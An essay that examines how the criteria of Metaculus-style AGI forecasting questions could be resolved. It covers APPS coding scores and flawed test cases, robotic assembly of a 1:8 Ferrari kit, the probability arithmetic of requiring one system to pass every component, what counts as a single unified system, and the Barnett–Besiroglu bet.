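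In an example problem from Inspect Evals' *APPS*, a free ready-made version of the test, a year is lucky if at most one of its digits is not zero. The program receives a year and must output the number of years until the next lucky one. For 201 the answer is 99, because the next lucky year is 300. The system sees a few examples like this and writes a program, which the grader runs on other inputs that the system never sees. A program that checked one year at a time would be correct, but it might run out of time, since the year can be as high as one billion. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex often failed problems by running out of time.

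Hendrycks and colleagues report two measures: the average share of test cases passed, and strict accuracy, the share of problems for which the program passes every test case. The first gives credit for programs that only partly work, so the strong bundle's 90% most naturally refers to strict accuracy. On that reading, a system has to get at least 2,700 of the 3,000 interview problems completely right, and a program that overlooks one special case gets no credit for that problem. Results on different test cases are not independent, because a correct program passes them all and a bad one fails many. If they were independent, a program would need a 99.5% chance of passing each of the average problem's 21 test cases to have a 90% chance of passing them all.

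The system also gets only one attempt at each problem. This matters a lot for weak systems. Codex solved about 4% of introductory problems with one attempt and 25% with a thousand. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a DeepMind system, distinguishes the number of programs a system writes from the number it submits. AlphaCode wrote a huge number of programs, tried them on the examples in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten. If a system did the same but submitted only one, that could arguably count as a single attempt. This seems fair as long as the system uses only the examples in the problem, because human programmers also run their code before handing it in. The question's author probably had a simpler test in mind, in which the model writes one program and the grader marks it.

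### The best APPS scores

The highest score reported by a developer seems to be 70.2%, for Claude 3 Opus, in Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024). The results table doesn't give a difficulty level, so the score may cover all the problems or only some of them. Either way, it is about 20 points below the required score.

Scores for interview problems alone are lower and depend heavily on the method. The first three of the table's four GPT-4 results come from the Inspect Evals documentation, two of them originally from other papers. The CodeChain result appears in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), and the Qwen result in *Code Is More Than Text* (2026).

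| Model | Method | Interview problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompt and model version unspecified | 13.75% |
| GPT-4 | One example in the prompt; 50 problems | 30% |
| GPT-4 | Extensive supporting software around the model | 54% |
| GPT-4 | CodeChain, in which the model revises its own programs | 55% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | One attempt | 31.5% |

GPT-4 would look four times worse to a resolver who read only the first row than to one who read the last GPT-4 row. The June 2026 result for Qwen3-Coder-30B is a reason not to assume that every modern model would pass. The same model solved 94.5% of HumanEval, an easier programming benchmark. But it is a fairly small open model, so its June result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

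### Faults in the APPS tests

Some APPS problems have so few test cases that a wrong program can pass. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 solutions from an early model that had passed problems with only two test cases, and found that 8 were wrong. They considered this a minor problem because eight is less than 1% of all the problems with two test cases. But when a model solves very few problems, the share of its passing solutions that are wrong matters more, and here it was two-thirds.

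The AlphaCode researchers got a similar figure. They examined 50 APPS problems that a small version of their model had "solved", and 60% of the solutions were wrong. The model had 10,000 tries at each problem, which gave it many chances to produce a wrong program that passed the tests. The rate should be far lower for a good model's first attempts.

For a system near 90%, the opposite fault, rejecting correct programs, is more worrying. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that this never happens, since the test cases came from websites with many users. *StepCoder* (2024) casts doubt on this assumption. It reports that some problems had missing inputs or outputs, reference solutions that would not run, or expected outputs that did not match what the solutions produced. The cleaned version, APPS+, keeps 7,456 problems, about three-quarters of the original number.

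This doesn't mean a quarter of APPS is impossible. The researchers also removed problems that only lacked a reference solution, which a system could still solve, and they corrected some faulty outputs instead of deleting the problem. We don't know how many of the 3,000 interview problems reject correct programs, but if more than 300 do, a perfect programmer would miss the pass mark, just as a perfect virologist would miss the MMLU floor.

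### Saturated and abandoned benchmarks

MMLU fell out of use once leading models scored so close to the limit set by errors in the test that further gains revealed little. Developers seem to have abandoned APPS while models still had plenty of room to improve on it. Anthropic reported an APPS score in March 2024, without figures for rival models, and left the benchmark out of its results three months later. Those later results kept HumanEval and added an internal test in which the model fixes bugs and adds features in real software projects.

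Academic researchers still use APPS. *MAS-OPD* (2026) includes it among six benchmarks, and *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (2026) uses 300 APPS test problems to limit cost. Developers tend to prefer newer problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, reports results on LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems, and on international programming contests.

On those contests, AI has gone well past the level the APPS component was meant to test. Hendrycks and colleagues give the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, as an example of their hardest category. At the 2026 contest, the system Ultra-CC scored 535.4 points, against 498.3 for the best human. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that the system competed live, under the same time limits, submission platform and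 internet restrictions as the humans. In later runs with a more general set-up, it averaged 521.7, and its worst run scored 495.0.

A resolver can't convert that into an APPS score, because Ultra-CC's general set-up writes and corrects programs over five rounds, while the APPS component allows one attempt. Other kinds of programming also remain difficult. On *DevBench* (2026), which tests whether models can complete code in realistic software, the best model, GPT-5.5, got only 43.5% right. That result is weak evidence about interview problems, which are short, self-contained puzzles. The best systems of late 2026 can very probably solve more than 90% of the sound ones at the first attempt, yet the highest published score is about 70%, from a model that is more than two years old.

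A pass mark of 90% makes this kind of gap in reported scores likely. Developers report a benchmark while it helps them show that a new model is better than the last one. Most stop as scores approach the top, which is about when a score is needed to resolve the question. A lower pass mark would reduce the risk but make the component easier. The question writer could instead allow a named successor to the benchmark, or arrange in advance for someone to run the original every year.

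### Running the old benchmarks

A resolver can produce the missing scores. Inspect Evals runs APPS with one command, and its default settings nearly match the criteria: interview problems, one attempt at each, and credit only if the program passes every test case. The default limit of 1,500 tokens (short pieces of text) needs raising, because a model that reasons at length could use them all before writing any code.

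Running these tests would cost little. If a model used 20,000 tokens per problem, at $20 per million tokens, all 3,000 interview problems would cost $1,200. At 1,000 tokens per question, all of MMLU would cost about $280. A tester could also start with 300 APPS problems. A score of 95% on those, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, would suggest that the full run was worth paying for.

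A score above 90% on the full set would settle the APPS component, but a score of 85% would be less clear because faulty tests might account for the shortfall. The tester could submit a sample of the failed programs to the websites the problems came from, where the original graders may have better test cases. If most of the programs passed there, the APPS tests would be at fault.

For MMLU, the tester should publish all 57 subject scores, first with the original key and then with the flawed questions removed. MMLU-Redux makes the second calculation easy for the 5,700 questions that experts checked. The resolver would still have to choose which set of scores counts, and it would be better to announce that choice before seeing them.

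## Judging the robot assembly component

The model-car component requires a robot to autonomously assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from human-readable instructions, so no downloadable benchmark can settle it. No demonstration by late 2026 seems to come close, although robots have managed easier versions of several of the skills involved.

### What the kit requires

The description fits the *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* kit from Agora Models. The company lists about 450 parts, mostly die-cast metal and plastic, which make a car 55 cm long with working suspension.

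The instructions combine text with photographs. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01*, the builder attaches the front spoiler to its bracket with a small screw and a Phillips screwdriver. The engine parts in *Pack 02* include mesh that can deform when touched and holes that may need slight adjustment for parts to fit. The builder connects fuel lines along routes shown in a picture (*Pack 03*) and fits a dial into the pressure gauge of a tiny fire extinguisher (*Pack 04*). In *Pack 06*, the builder lines up the holes of several suspension parts before screwing them together.

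The stages run past number 100 in *Pack 12*. At ten minutes a stage, 100 stages would take nearly 17 hours. The build could take longer, since a hobbyist in the forum thread *LARGE SCALE MODEL BUILD THREAD. 1/12th, 1/8th scales* spent about an hour and a half on one wheel of another large kit.

A robot therefore has to read the manual, find and grip small parts, fasten them, correct its mistakes and keep working for many hours.

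### Reading the manual

AI models can follow assembly manuals, but not reliably. *Manual2Skill++* (Tie, Sun et al., 2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the manuals for 21 items, including IKEA furniture and toys, and pictures of the parts with every hole numbered. The model had to work out which holes each dowel or screw should join. It got every connection right in 49% of the steps.

The system also needed an exact 3D model of each part. The Ferrari's manufacturer presumably has such files, but they are not human-readable instructions, so a strict resolver would not let the robot use them.

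*JARVIS* (2026) tests models on LEGO manuals that contain only pictures. Before any building began, the best model correctly identified 25% of the required steps. The Ferrari's written instructions should be easier to follow, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. Reading manuals is probably the ability that will improve most from general progress in AI.

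### Gripping and fastening

The closest demonstration on real hardware is *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which two robot arms assembled full-size IKEA furniture. To train the system, a person steered the arms by remote control through 50 assemblies of a side table and 100 of a chair. The robot then built the table in 11 of 15 attempts and the chair in 6 of 15. With simulated examples added to the training, it built the table in 14 of 15.

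The furniture was much easier to assemble than the Ferrari. The researchers replaced the screws with magnets, which snap together once the parts are within about 1 cm of the right position. Each part started within 3 cm of a fixed spot, and the robot received a short written command for each stage instead of a manual.

When Ma and colleagues tightened the alignment tolerance in simulation from 1 cm to 2.5 mm for small parts and from 2 cm to 5 mm for large ones, average success fell from 80% to 18%. A small screw in a model car presumably requires even tighter alignment. Bad grips caused 35 of the 61 failures in the standard simulated test.

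*AlphaNIST*, an October 2026 project, shows more precise work, though only in simulation. Its robot arm practises on a test board from the US standards agency, with parts as small as 4 mm and nuts that jam if they go on at an angle. The robot learned by trial and error, with no human demonstrations, and a video shows it completing a ten-part assembly four times. A robot can evidently learn fine fastening if it practises enough on the same parts, but someone building the Ferrari from the manual handles many of the parts only once.

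This evidence could soon be out of date. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes a shift in simulated robot training from walking towards delicate tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables, which resemble parts of the Ferrari build.

### Correcting mistakes over hundreds of steps

Small failure rates add up over a long assembly. Ma and colleagues' robot fitted each part of the side table at least 93% of the time when they tested the parts separately, but without the simulated examples it completed the whole table only 73% of the time. In Tie and colleagues' simulation, the robot made 74% of the individual connections in a model aeroplane. If failures were independent and the robot had one try at each connection, it would make all 12 less than 3% of the time.

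Some robots are far more reliable at other tasks. Clark writes in *Import AI 466* that a robot from the start-up Sunday folded clothes with a 99.1% success rate. But a robot that fitted each of the Ferrari's 450 parts with that reliability, and could not correct its mistakes, would finish the car less than 2% of the time. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten mistakes, it would finish about 67% of the time.

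Robots have so far shown little ability to recover when an assembly goes wrong. The *JARVIS* researchers disturbed 25 assemblies and gave the AI a chance to recover. The average score rose from 54.7 to 55.1 out of 100, and only eight of the tasks improved. Ma and colleagues report that their robot did sometimes let go of a chair seat and grip it again, which they attribute to similar corrections in the human demonstrations.

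The ability to work for hours is the least tested. Ma and colleagues' longest assembly takes about two and a half minutes. Sunday's robot folded hundreds of garments, but a badly folded shirt doesn't affect the next one. In assembly, a misplaced bracket can stop the builder 50 stages later. A robot also needs to remember what it has already done. RoboTTT, a new robot model that Docca mentions, may help because it can take in about a thousand times as much of its recent visual and movement history as leading models.

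### Language models in charge of robots

A general-purpose language model could in principle read the manual and direct the arms itself. *JARVIS* tested nine models on this with a simulated arm, which they controlled by writing short programs that called ready-made skills such as gripping and placing a brick. The best model scored 17 out of 100, even though a brick counted as placed if it was within 5 cm of its target, or about six studs on a LEGO plate. When few bricks were already in place, the average score of three leading models fell from 40 for one or two bricks to 18 for three to five.

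Ma and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the smaller job of checking camera images once a second and deciding when the robot should move on to the next stage. The average success rate in simulation was 6%, compared with 80% when the robot's own model tracked progress.

Anthropic's trials with a robot dog are more encouraging, though they involved no assembly. In August 2025, two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to program the dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team using the company's model Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

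In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude work with a robot dog without a human team. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had struggled even to connect to the robot. Claude Opus 4.7 finished four tasks, including connecting to the dog's sensors, in under ten minutes, while the faster human team took 181 minutes. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

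Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the ball back to the starting point. People could do it with a handheld controller after practice, because they saw the ball drifting and adjusted. Easing a part into a tight hole requires similar corrections. The trials are good evidence that a language model can get an unfamiliar robot working, but they did not test detailed control of its movements.

The table shows what each demonstration contributes.

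| Demonstration | Setting | Task-specific training or help | Abilities shown | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Real arms | 50 or 100 human demonstrations per item; magnets instead of screws | Gripping and aligning large parts; some regripping | Manuals, screws, small parts |
| Tie and colleagues | Simulation | Exact 3D models; each part starts 2 cm above its place | Reading manuals; inserting parts and tightening screws | Finding and picking up parts; long builds |
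| *JARVIS* | Simulation | Ready-made gripping and placing skills | Some reading of picture manuals; placing a few bricks | Precision, recovery, long builds |
| *AlphaNIST* | Simulation | Extensive practice on the same parts | Gripping and fastening small parts | Manuals, real hardware, long builds |
| Sunday's robot | Real robot | Extra training on data from the company's own robots | Reliable handling of cloth | Assembly |
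| Ilie and colleagues | Real robot dog | No special robotics training | Connecting to and programming an unfamiliar robot | Hands; fine control |

A team could not simply combine these systems, because each relies on help that the Ferrari task rules out or makes impractical. *AssemState* (2026), which studies how models interpret furniture manuals and position parts, also concludes that reliable assembly from start to finish remains an open problem.

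### What counts as an equivalent kit

Agora Models made 60 sets of the Ferrari and sells them only to its club members. A robotics team might get one, but probably not the dozens it would need for practice and failed attempts, so the words "or an equivalent" are likely to matter.

LEGO's *Ferrari Daytona SP3* would be a poor substitute, even though it is also a 1:8 scale Ferrari and, at 59 cm, slightly longer. Its pieces press together, so the robot would need no screwdriver, and it would have no deformable mesh to protect. Equivalence should depend on the work involved rather than the subject of the model. A die-cast motorcycle with hundreds of small parts and screws would be a better match, while an IKEA chair would be far too easy.

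Before accepting a substitute kit, a resolver could compare the number of parts, the size of the smallest ones, the tools required and the number of flexible pieces. The robot's training also matters, because the component is meant to indicate general robotic ability, and a robot that had copied hundreds of human demonstrations of one kit would show little of it. Allowing substitutes helps because the resolver could choose a kit the developer had never seen and announce it on the day of the test.

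Someone also has to judge the finished car. Leftover parts would not necessarily mean a mistake, since the Ferrari comes with two sets of tyres and two rear wings. Checking that the suspension moves and the body fits properly would be more useful. The criteria don't appear to require a particular success rate, so one complete car would probably be enough, even after many failures.

### What "appropriate actuators" allows

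The criteria describe a system "equipped with appropriate actuators", so the AI doesn't need a body of its own. The developer can choose any arms, grippers and powered screwdrivers. But specialised equipment can do much of the AI's work. If a tray holds every part in the right position and the parts attach with magnets, the AI doesn't have to find or fasten them.

A resolver could distinguish hardware failures from AI failures by asking a person to build the kit with the same robot by remote control. If the person succeeds, the hardware is good enough, and any failures come from the AI. In Ma and colleagues' training sessions, people completed the furniture with the same arms, so the robot's failures were mainly failures of control. The resolver should also rule out trays, jigs and modified parts that a human builder would not have.

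The phrase also lets a developer claim that its model could build the car if it had suitable hands. A resolver should be wary of settling the component on such a claim. Even success in simulation is a poor substitute for a real build. Ma and colleagues' robot completed the side table 98% of the time in simulation and 73% in reality when it trained only on real demonstrations.

"Autonomously" also needs a definition that limits human help. Approving commands, as the researcher did in the robot-dog trial, seems harmless if the approvals give the AI no information about the assembly. But a person who hands the robot a screw it has dropped is doing part of the task.

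### Should a test of AGI include manual work?

Critics think this component makes the strong bundle too strict. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system could do most remote work, or speed up scientific research, while the question stayed open because no robot had built a car.

Opus 4.7 shows how large the gap can be. Clark reports that it rewrote a piece of software in 14 hours, a job that the research groups METR and Epoch AI estimated would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The same model couldn't nudge a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. Someone who wants to know when AI will transform office work would learn more from the software result.

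People on the other side hold that human-level generality includes what people do with their hands. This view is older than the current models. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* lists an "Ikea test", credited to Marcus, in which an AI reads flat-pack instructions and controls a robot to assemble the furniture. It also lists a test, credited to Wozniak, in which a machine makes coffee in an unfamiliar home. The OECD includes manipulation and robotic intelligence among the nine domains it uses to compare AI with human skills. Aguirre's table of human capacities in *Keep the Future Human* includes embodied intelligence, although the weak question, which Aguirre almost certainly wrote, has no physical task.

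One reply is that a person who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent. The wording about actuators partly answers this, because the test supplies the hands and measures whether the AI can use them. The main disagreement is over whether that skill is part of general intelligence. Much of the skill is perception, planning and learning from mistakes, which most definitions of AGI would include, but some of it is closer to a trained reflex.

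The dispute would matter less if the two abilities arrived together. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argues that an AGI able to do remote work could probably operate robots too, once people had built suitable ones. If so, the component adds only a modest delay, and a long delay would suggest that the system was less general than its office work implied. The robot-dog trials give this some support, since Claude's robotics skills improved without Anthropic setting out to improve them. But the improvement was mostly in programming, and the evidence on robot hands is much weaker.

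The robot assembly component suits a question about replacing human labour in general, because so much labour is physical, but it fits poorly in a question about remote work or AI research. A platform could cover both by asking two otherwise identical questions, one with the model car task and one without. The gap between the forecasts would show how much delay people expect from robotics.

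## Requiring one system to pass everything

Both Metaculus questions require one system to pass all four tests, so a system that passes only three does not resolve the question. A system qualifies on the date it passes the last of the four tests, and the question resolves when the first system qualifies.

Suppose system A passes the Turing test and the Winograd and SAT components in 2026, but doesn't learn *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2030. System B learns the game in 2027 and passes the rest in 2029. Between them, the two systems have passed every test by 2027, but the question doesn't resolve until 2029, when B becomes the first system to pass them all.

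### The arithmetic of the all-of rule

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of meeting each of four components by a given year. If the outcomes are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chance of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the system will meet either all four or none, the chance is 80%.

The true figure is almost certainly between these. More computing power and better training methods tend to improve exam scores, conversation and game play at the same time. Some components also overlap. A judge in a Turing test can ask a Winograd schema or an SAT problem, so a system that survives determined questioning can probably handle both. But each component has obstacles that general progress doesn't remove, such as the need to recruit judges or to have a developer disclose what was in the training data.

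A simple model of this has two equally likely futures. If AI advances quickly, the system has a 95% chance of passing each of the four components, and if it advances slowly, 65%. The average chance per component is still 80%. If the components are independent within each future, the chance of passing all four is 81% in the fast future and 18% in the slow one, for an average of 50%.

| How the four outcomes are related | Chance of meeting all four |
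|---|---|
| They always arrive together | 80% |
| They share a fast or slow pace of progress | 50% |
| They are independent | 41% |
| At most one component ever fails | 20% |

The last row is the mathematical minimum. Reaching it would require success on some components to make failure on another more likely. That can happen to a limited extent, since extra training on one task sometimes makes a network worse at others.

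The rule also pushes the median date later than many people would guess. If each of the four components has a median of 2030 and they are independent, the chance that the system meets all of them by 2030 is only 6%. The bundle's median is the year by which each component has an 84% chance of being met, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

A forecaster can allow for dependence by estimating the chance of meeting each component given that the system has already met the earlier ones. For example, chances of 80%, 90%, 95% and 95% multiply to 65%. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method with ten steps to estimate the chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their step estimates ranged from 16% to 95% and multiplied to 0.4%. They warn that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".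 The result will be too low if the forecaster overlooks alternative routes to the same outcome or forgets to update the later estimates on the earlier successes.

A bundle's criteria fix its components, so overlooked routes are a smaller problem. But it is easy to forget to update the probability of passing one test given that the system has passed others. An 80% chance of passing the Winograd schema test may be sensible for an unknown system, but it is far too low for one that has already convinced well-informed judges that it is human.

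### Which component sets the date

The chance that a system meets every component can't be higher than its chance of meeting the least likely one. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, uses this to criticise the Metaculus community's forecast, which was then a 25% chance that a system would meet the whole weak bundle by July 2024. The essay considers the Turing test the hardest component because it is the only adversarial one, meaning that judges can aim their questions at any weakness they find. Its author found it hard to imagine a system passing that test so soon, and none had done so by the end of July 2024.

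A commenter replied that it would be better to imagine AI that fully automates AI research, since AI would be able to win the silver medal soon afterwards. If so, one breakthrough could lead to AI passing all the tests in quick succession. The essay's author thought automating research might be even harder than winning the medal, because very few humans are research geniuses and a program doesn't need to be one to pass as human.

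Traders on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* also disagreed about which requirements were the obstacle. One bet against weak AGI by that date because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the unified-system clause. Another thought that only the Turing test and unification remained, and called unification "somewhat subjective".

After GPT-6 Astra's run at *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Turing test looks like the component of the weak bundle most likely to be passed last, and so to determine when the question resolves. However, some versions of the bundle limit the number of SAT exams in the training data. Read strictly, that condition could be the last one met, because making a model more capable doesn't reduce the number of exams it has seen.

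The probability of the strong bundle depends mostly on the model car test. If there is a 25% chance that a general-purpose system can build the car by 2030, and a 90% chance that such a system also passes the other three tests, the chance that one system passes all four is 22.5%. Certainty that it would pass the other three would raise this only to 25%. A forecaster should therefore spend most of the time on robotics, and on whether the first robot to build the car will be a general-purpose system.

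### Three models and one pass each

Ethan Mollick's February 2026 tally leaves out the unified-system clause, which bars combining different systems' successes. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Blockchain.News reports that he posted much the same list again in March. Some of the credits are doubtful, but even if all three are right, no model on the list has more than one of the four passes it needs.

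None of the older models could have passed all three tests. GPT-3 accepted only text, so it couldn't take an exam from images of the pages. GPT-4 fell just short on WinoGrande, and its successor, GPT-4-Turbo, failed the more demanding Turing tests. GPT-4.5 might have passed all three, but Mollick credits it only with the Turing test.

The tally is still a reasonable rough guide to overall progress in AI. Newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, so three passes by separate models make it more likely that one later model could pass all three tests, though someone would still have to test that model.

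### Could a single 2026 model meet all three?

GPT-6 Astra is the obvious candidate because of its run at the game. After its release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, without defining it. In response, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. A resolver needs to make the same kind of comparison for the weak bundle, using four results from one model.

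Astra would very probably pass the Winograd component, and also the SAT component in the versions that don't limit training data. It is less certain to pass the Turing test. GPT-5, an older model, passed in 15-minute games with a persona prompt, so Astra could plausibly do at least as well against similar judges. Nobody seems to have tested Astra against the well-informed judges that the Metaculus administrators had in mind. A single 2026 model can therefore probably meet all three components if the Turing test is interpreted leniently, but it is unclear whether one can under the stricter interpretation.

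The tester should use the same version of the model throughout, since developers often sell different models under similar names. Using a different prompt for each test seems acceptable. GPT-4.5 needed a prompt to act as an introverted young person to pass the Turing test, and that prompt would be unsuitable for the SAT. People also get different instructions for an exam and a game. A prompt that lists the moves for *Montezuma's Revenge* seems unacceptable, because it would give the model part of the solution.

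### What counts as one system

#### A model fine-tuned on all four tests

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to particular tasks. Matuschak was "pretty confident" that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could pass everything in the weak bundle except the game, for which the model responded too slowly. Running it on a dedicated machine, with a single token for each command, might have made it fast enough.

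Forum users have argued over whether such a model would qualify. The argument against is that the clause requires "a single system applicable to many problems", which seems to exclude a model trained for four particular tests. The argument for is that a fine-tuned network uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every task. It has no separate parts for exams and games, so it is not cobbled together from sub-systems.

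The permissive reading is stronger. The clause doesn't mention training, but some of the components allow it. The game component allows up to 100 hours of practice, and the fuller versions of the SAT component allow training on a few exams and any number of other mathematics problems. A writer who wanted to ban training for the tests probably wouldn't have set these allowances. The fine-tuned model must stay within them and should still be able to do other things, although the criteria provide no way to check that. This reading doesn't settle whether the model's success would show general intelligence.

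The AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage address tailoring more directly in their bet on whether AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that "10 completely separate systems" should not do the tasks, but they allow some tailoring, since people also need to see films before they can write a great screenplay. They suggest a budget of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A judge can check a budget more easily than decide what "unified" means, but only if the developer discloses its spending and staff time.

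#### A model that calls other programs

Suppose a language model takes the SAT itself but uses a separate program, trained only on Atari games, to play the Atari game. The model could watch the screen and describe the game's progress, so it would satisfy the clause's own illustration of a system that can report its progress during play. It should still fail, because the game-playing program is the kind of specialised sub-system that the clause excludes. The illustration is useful for identifying systems that can't talk about what they are doing, but being able to describe a game doesn't show that the model is the one playing it.

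Calculators and general programming tools are easier to accept, since they contain no solution to any of the tests. Programs that the model writes during a test seem acceptable too. In one set-up, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code while it played unfamiliar games. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. That distinction is fair when comparing Astra with people, but Astra is still one system, since it wrote the programs itself.

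Robots will make this harder to judge. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several kinds of robot, through interfaces that ranged from direct motor commands to high-level instructions. With higher-level instructions, other software does more of the work. A developer attempting the strong bundle might well pair a language model with a separate network that moves the arms. If that network can handle any object, it is reasonable to treat it as part of one general system. A network trained only to assemble the Ferrari would be a specialised sub-system, even if the language model could describe the build well.

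#### A product that routes requests between models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* calls GPT-5 "a unified system" but describes several models. A fast model answers most questions, a slower one reasons about harder problems, and a router chooses between them based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. Smaller versions take over when a user reaches the usage limit. The programmer Simon Willison described GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a "weird hybrid that switches between different models".

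OpenAI's use of the word "unified" doesn't establish that a product is a single system, because a company can call any product unified. If every product with a router counted, the clause would exclude almost nothing. Someone could put Mollick's three models and an Atari program behind one chat window, and the collection would count as a single system.

GPT-5 is a milder case than that, since its models are general-purpose and differ mainly in speed and depth of reasoning. But a follow-up question about an SAT answer might go to a different model from the one that solved the problem, and that model could invent a plausible explanation. The simplest solution is to avoid the router by running the reasoning model alone on every component, which testers could do because OpenAI gave programmers direct access to it. The company also said it planned to merge the models into one, which would remove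 the problem for later versions.

#### A model with a purpose-built harness

A harness controls the images and button presses that pass between a model and a game. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the harness also determines which tools the model can use and what information it retains between requests. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra scored 62.7% at best with a standard harness that kept only the notes the model selected to carry forward. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra scored up to 99.9%, and it still reached 96.7% with the reasoning effort set to none.

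Constantin's title is an overstatement, because neither harness told Astra how to solve the games. Better memory management helps with many kinds of task, so a system that uses it still counts as one system. A harness built for one game is more questionable. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how CozyBlaze connected Astra to *Portal*. The harness paused the game and gave the model its character's position as well as screenshots. CozyBlaze said the run shouldn't count as a standardised test of AI ability.

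If a developer built a different harness of this kind for each component, the resolution would depend on what "system" means. The model's weights would be the same for every component, but the weak question requires "a single unified software system", and a harness is software. On that wording, one model in four purpose-built harnesses looks like four systems.

A resolver could avoid the dispute by asking for one general-purpose harness that lets the model see a screen and use a keyboard and mouse. The model could then chat with the judges in one window, read the scanned SAT in another and play the game in an emulator, using the keys in place of a joystick. For the strong bundle, the harness would also need a connection to the robot.

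## Counting passes or adding scores instead of requiring everything

Under an all-of rule, one unmet component keeps the question open, even if the test is at fault rather than the system. A k-of-n rule allows some misses. If a system meets the four components in 2024, 2026, 2027 and 2031, the question resolves in 2031 under an all-of rule but in 2027 under a three-of-four rule. Question writers can instead require a minimum total score across all components, so that strong results can make up for weak ones. Two public bets have used counts, and a 2025 definition of AGI uses a weighted score.

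### The Barnett–Besiroglu bet

In April 2022 a forum post gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong question, and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu thought this was much too high. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen by a deadline, so an opponent would win if any two happened. The table lists the events with Barnett's later verdict on each.

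| Event | Barnett's verdict in hindsight |
|---|---|
| More than 80% on every MMLU subject | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| A training run that uses over 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices | Likely if computing power kept doubling every six months |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
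| More than 80% of APPS competition-level problems at the first attempt | Wrong programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | A former contestant may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Still thought the prediction was right |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

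The bet had two versions. Both sides would stake the same amount in the first, which had a deadline of 1 January 2026. In the second, with a deadline of 1 January 2030, the opponent would stake three times as much as Barnett and Besiroglu, so the bet made sense only for someone more than 75% sure of winning. One person accepted each version. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it worth taking at those odds.

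The small number of takers is weak evidence about what people believed. One critic pointed out that someone could agree with the original post's 30% and still sensibly decline both versions of the bet. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should have given a much higher chance to two of them happening. Others objected that a person who expects a catastrophe by 2030 has little use for winnings that arrive in 2030.

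The bet had no unified-system clause. Any model, or any group of models working together, could produce an event, and the two events could come from different companies. The events could also be closely related. Two of the seven were about mathematics, so progress in mathematics alone could decide a bet about the approach of AGI.

### The MATH dataset was easier than it looked

In June 2022 Google's Minerva model solved about half of MATH, where the previous best score was 6.9%. Barnett then downloaded the dataset and looked at the problems, and two days later put the chance of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He had previously relied on other people's descriptions of the dataset, including its creators', and on the hard examples that bloggers liked to show. Many of the problems needed little more than putting numbers into a formula, and the website Wolfram Alpha could already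 solve some. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, which was small and old even then.

Barnett concluded that the dataset was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. His median date for AGI moved by only a few years. One of his opponents disagreed, arguing that the low score had hidden what existing models could do, and that learning they could do more was still a reason to expect AGI sooner. Both points seem right. The opponent also offered a second bet with a harder benchmark in place of MATH, but Barnett declined because he didn't want to research a replacement.

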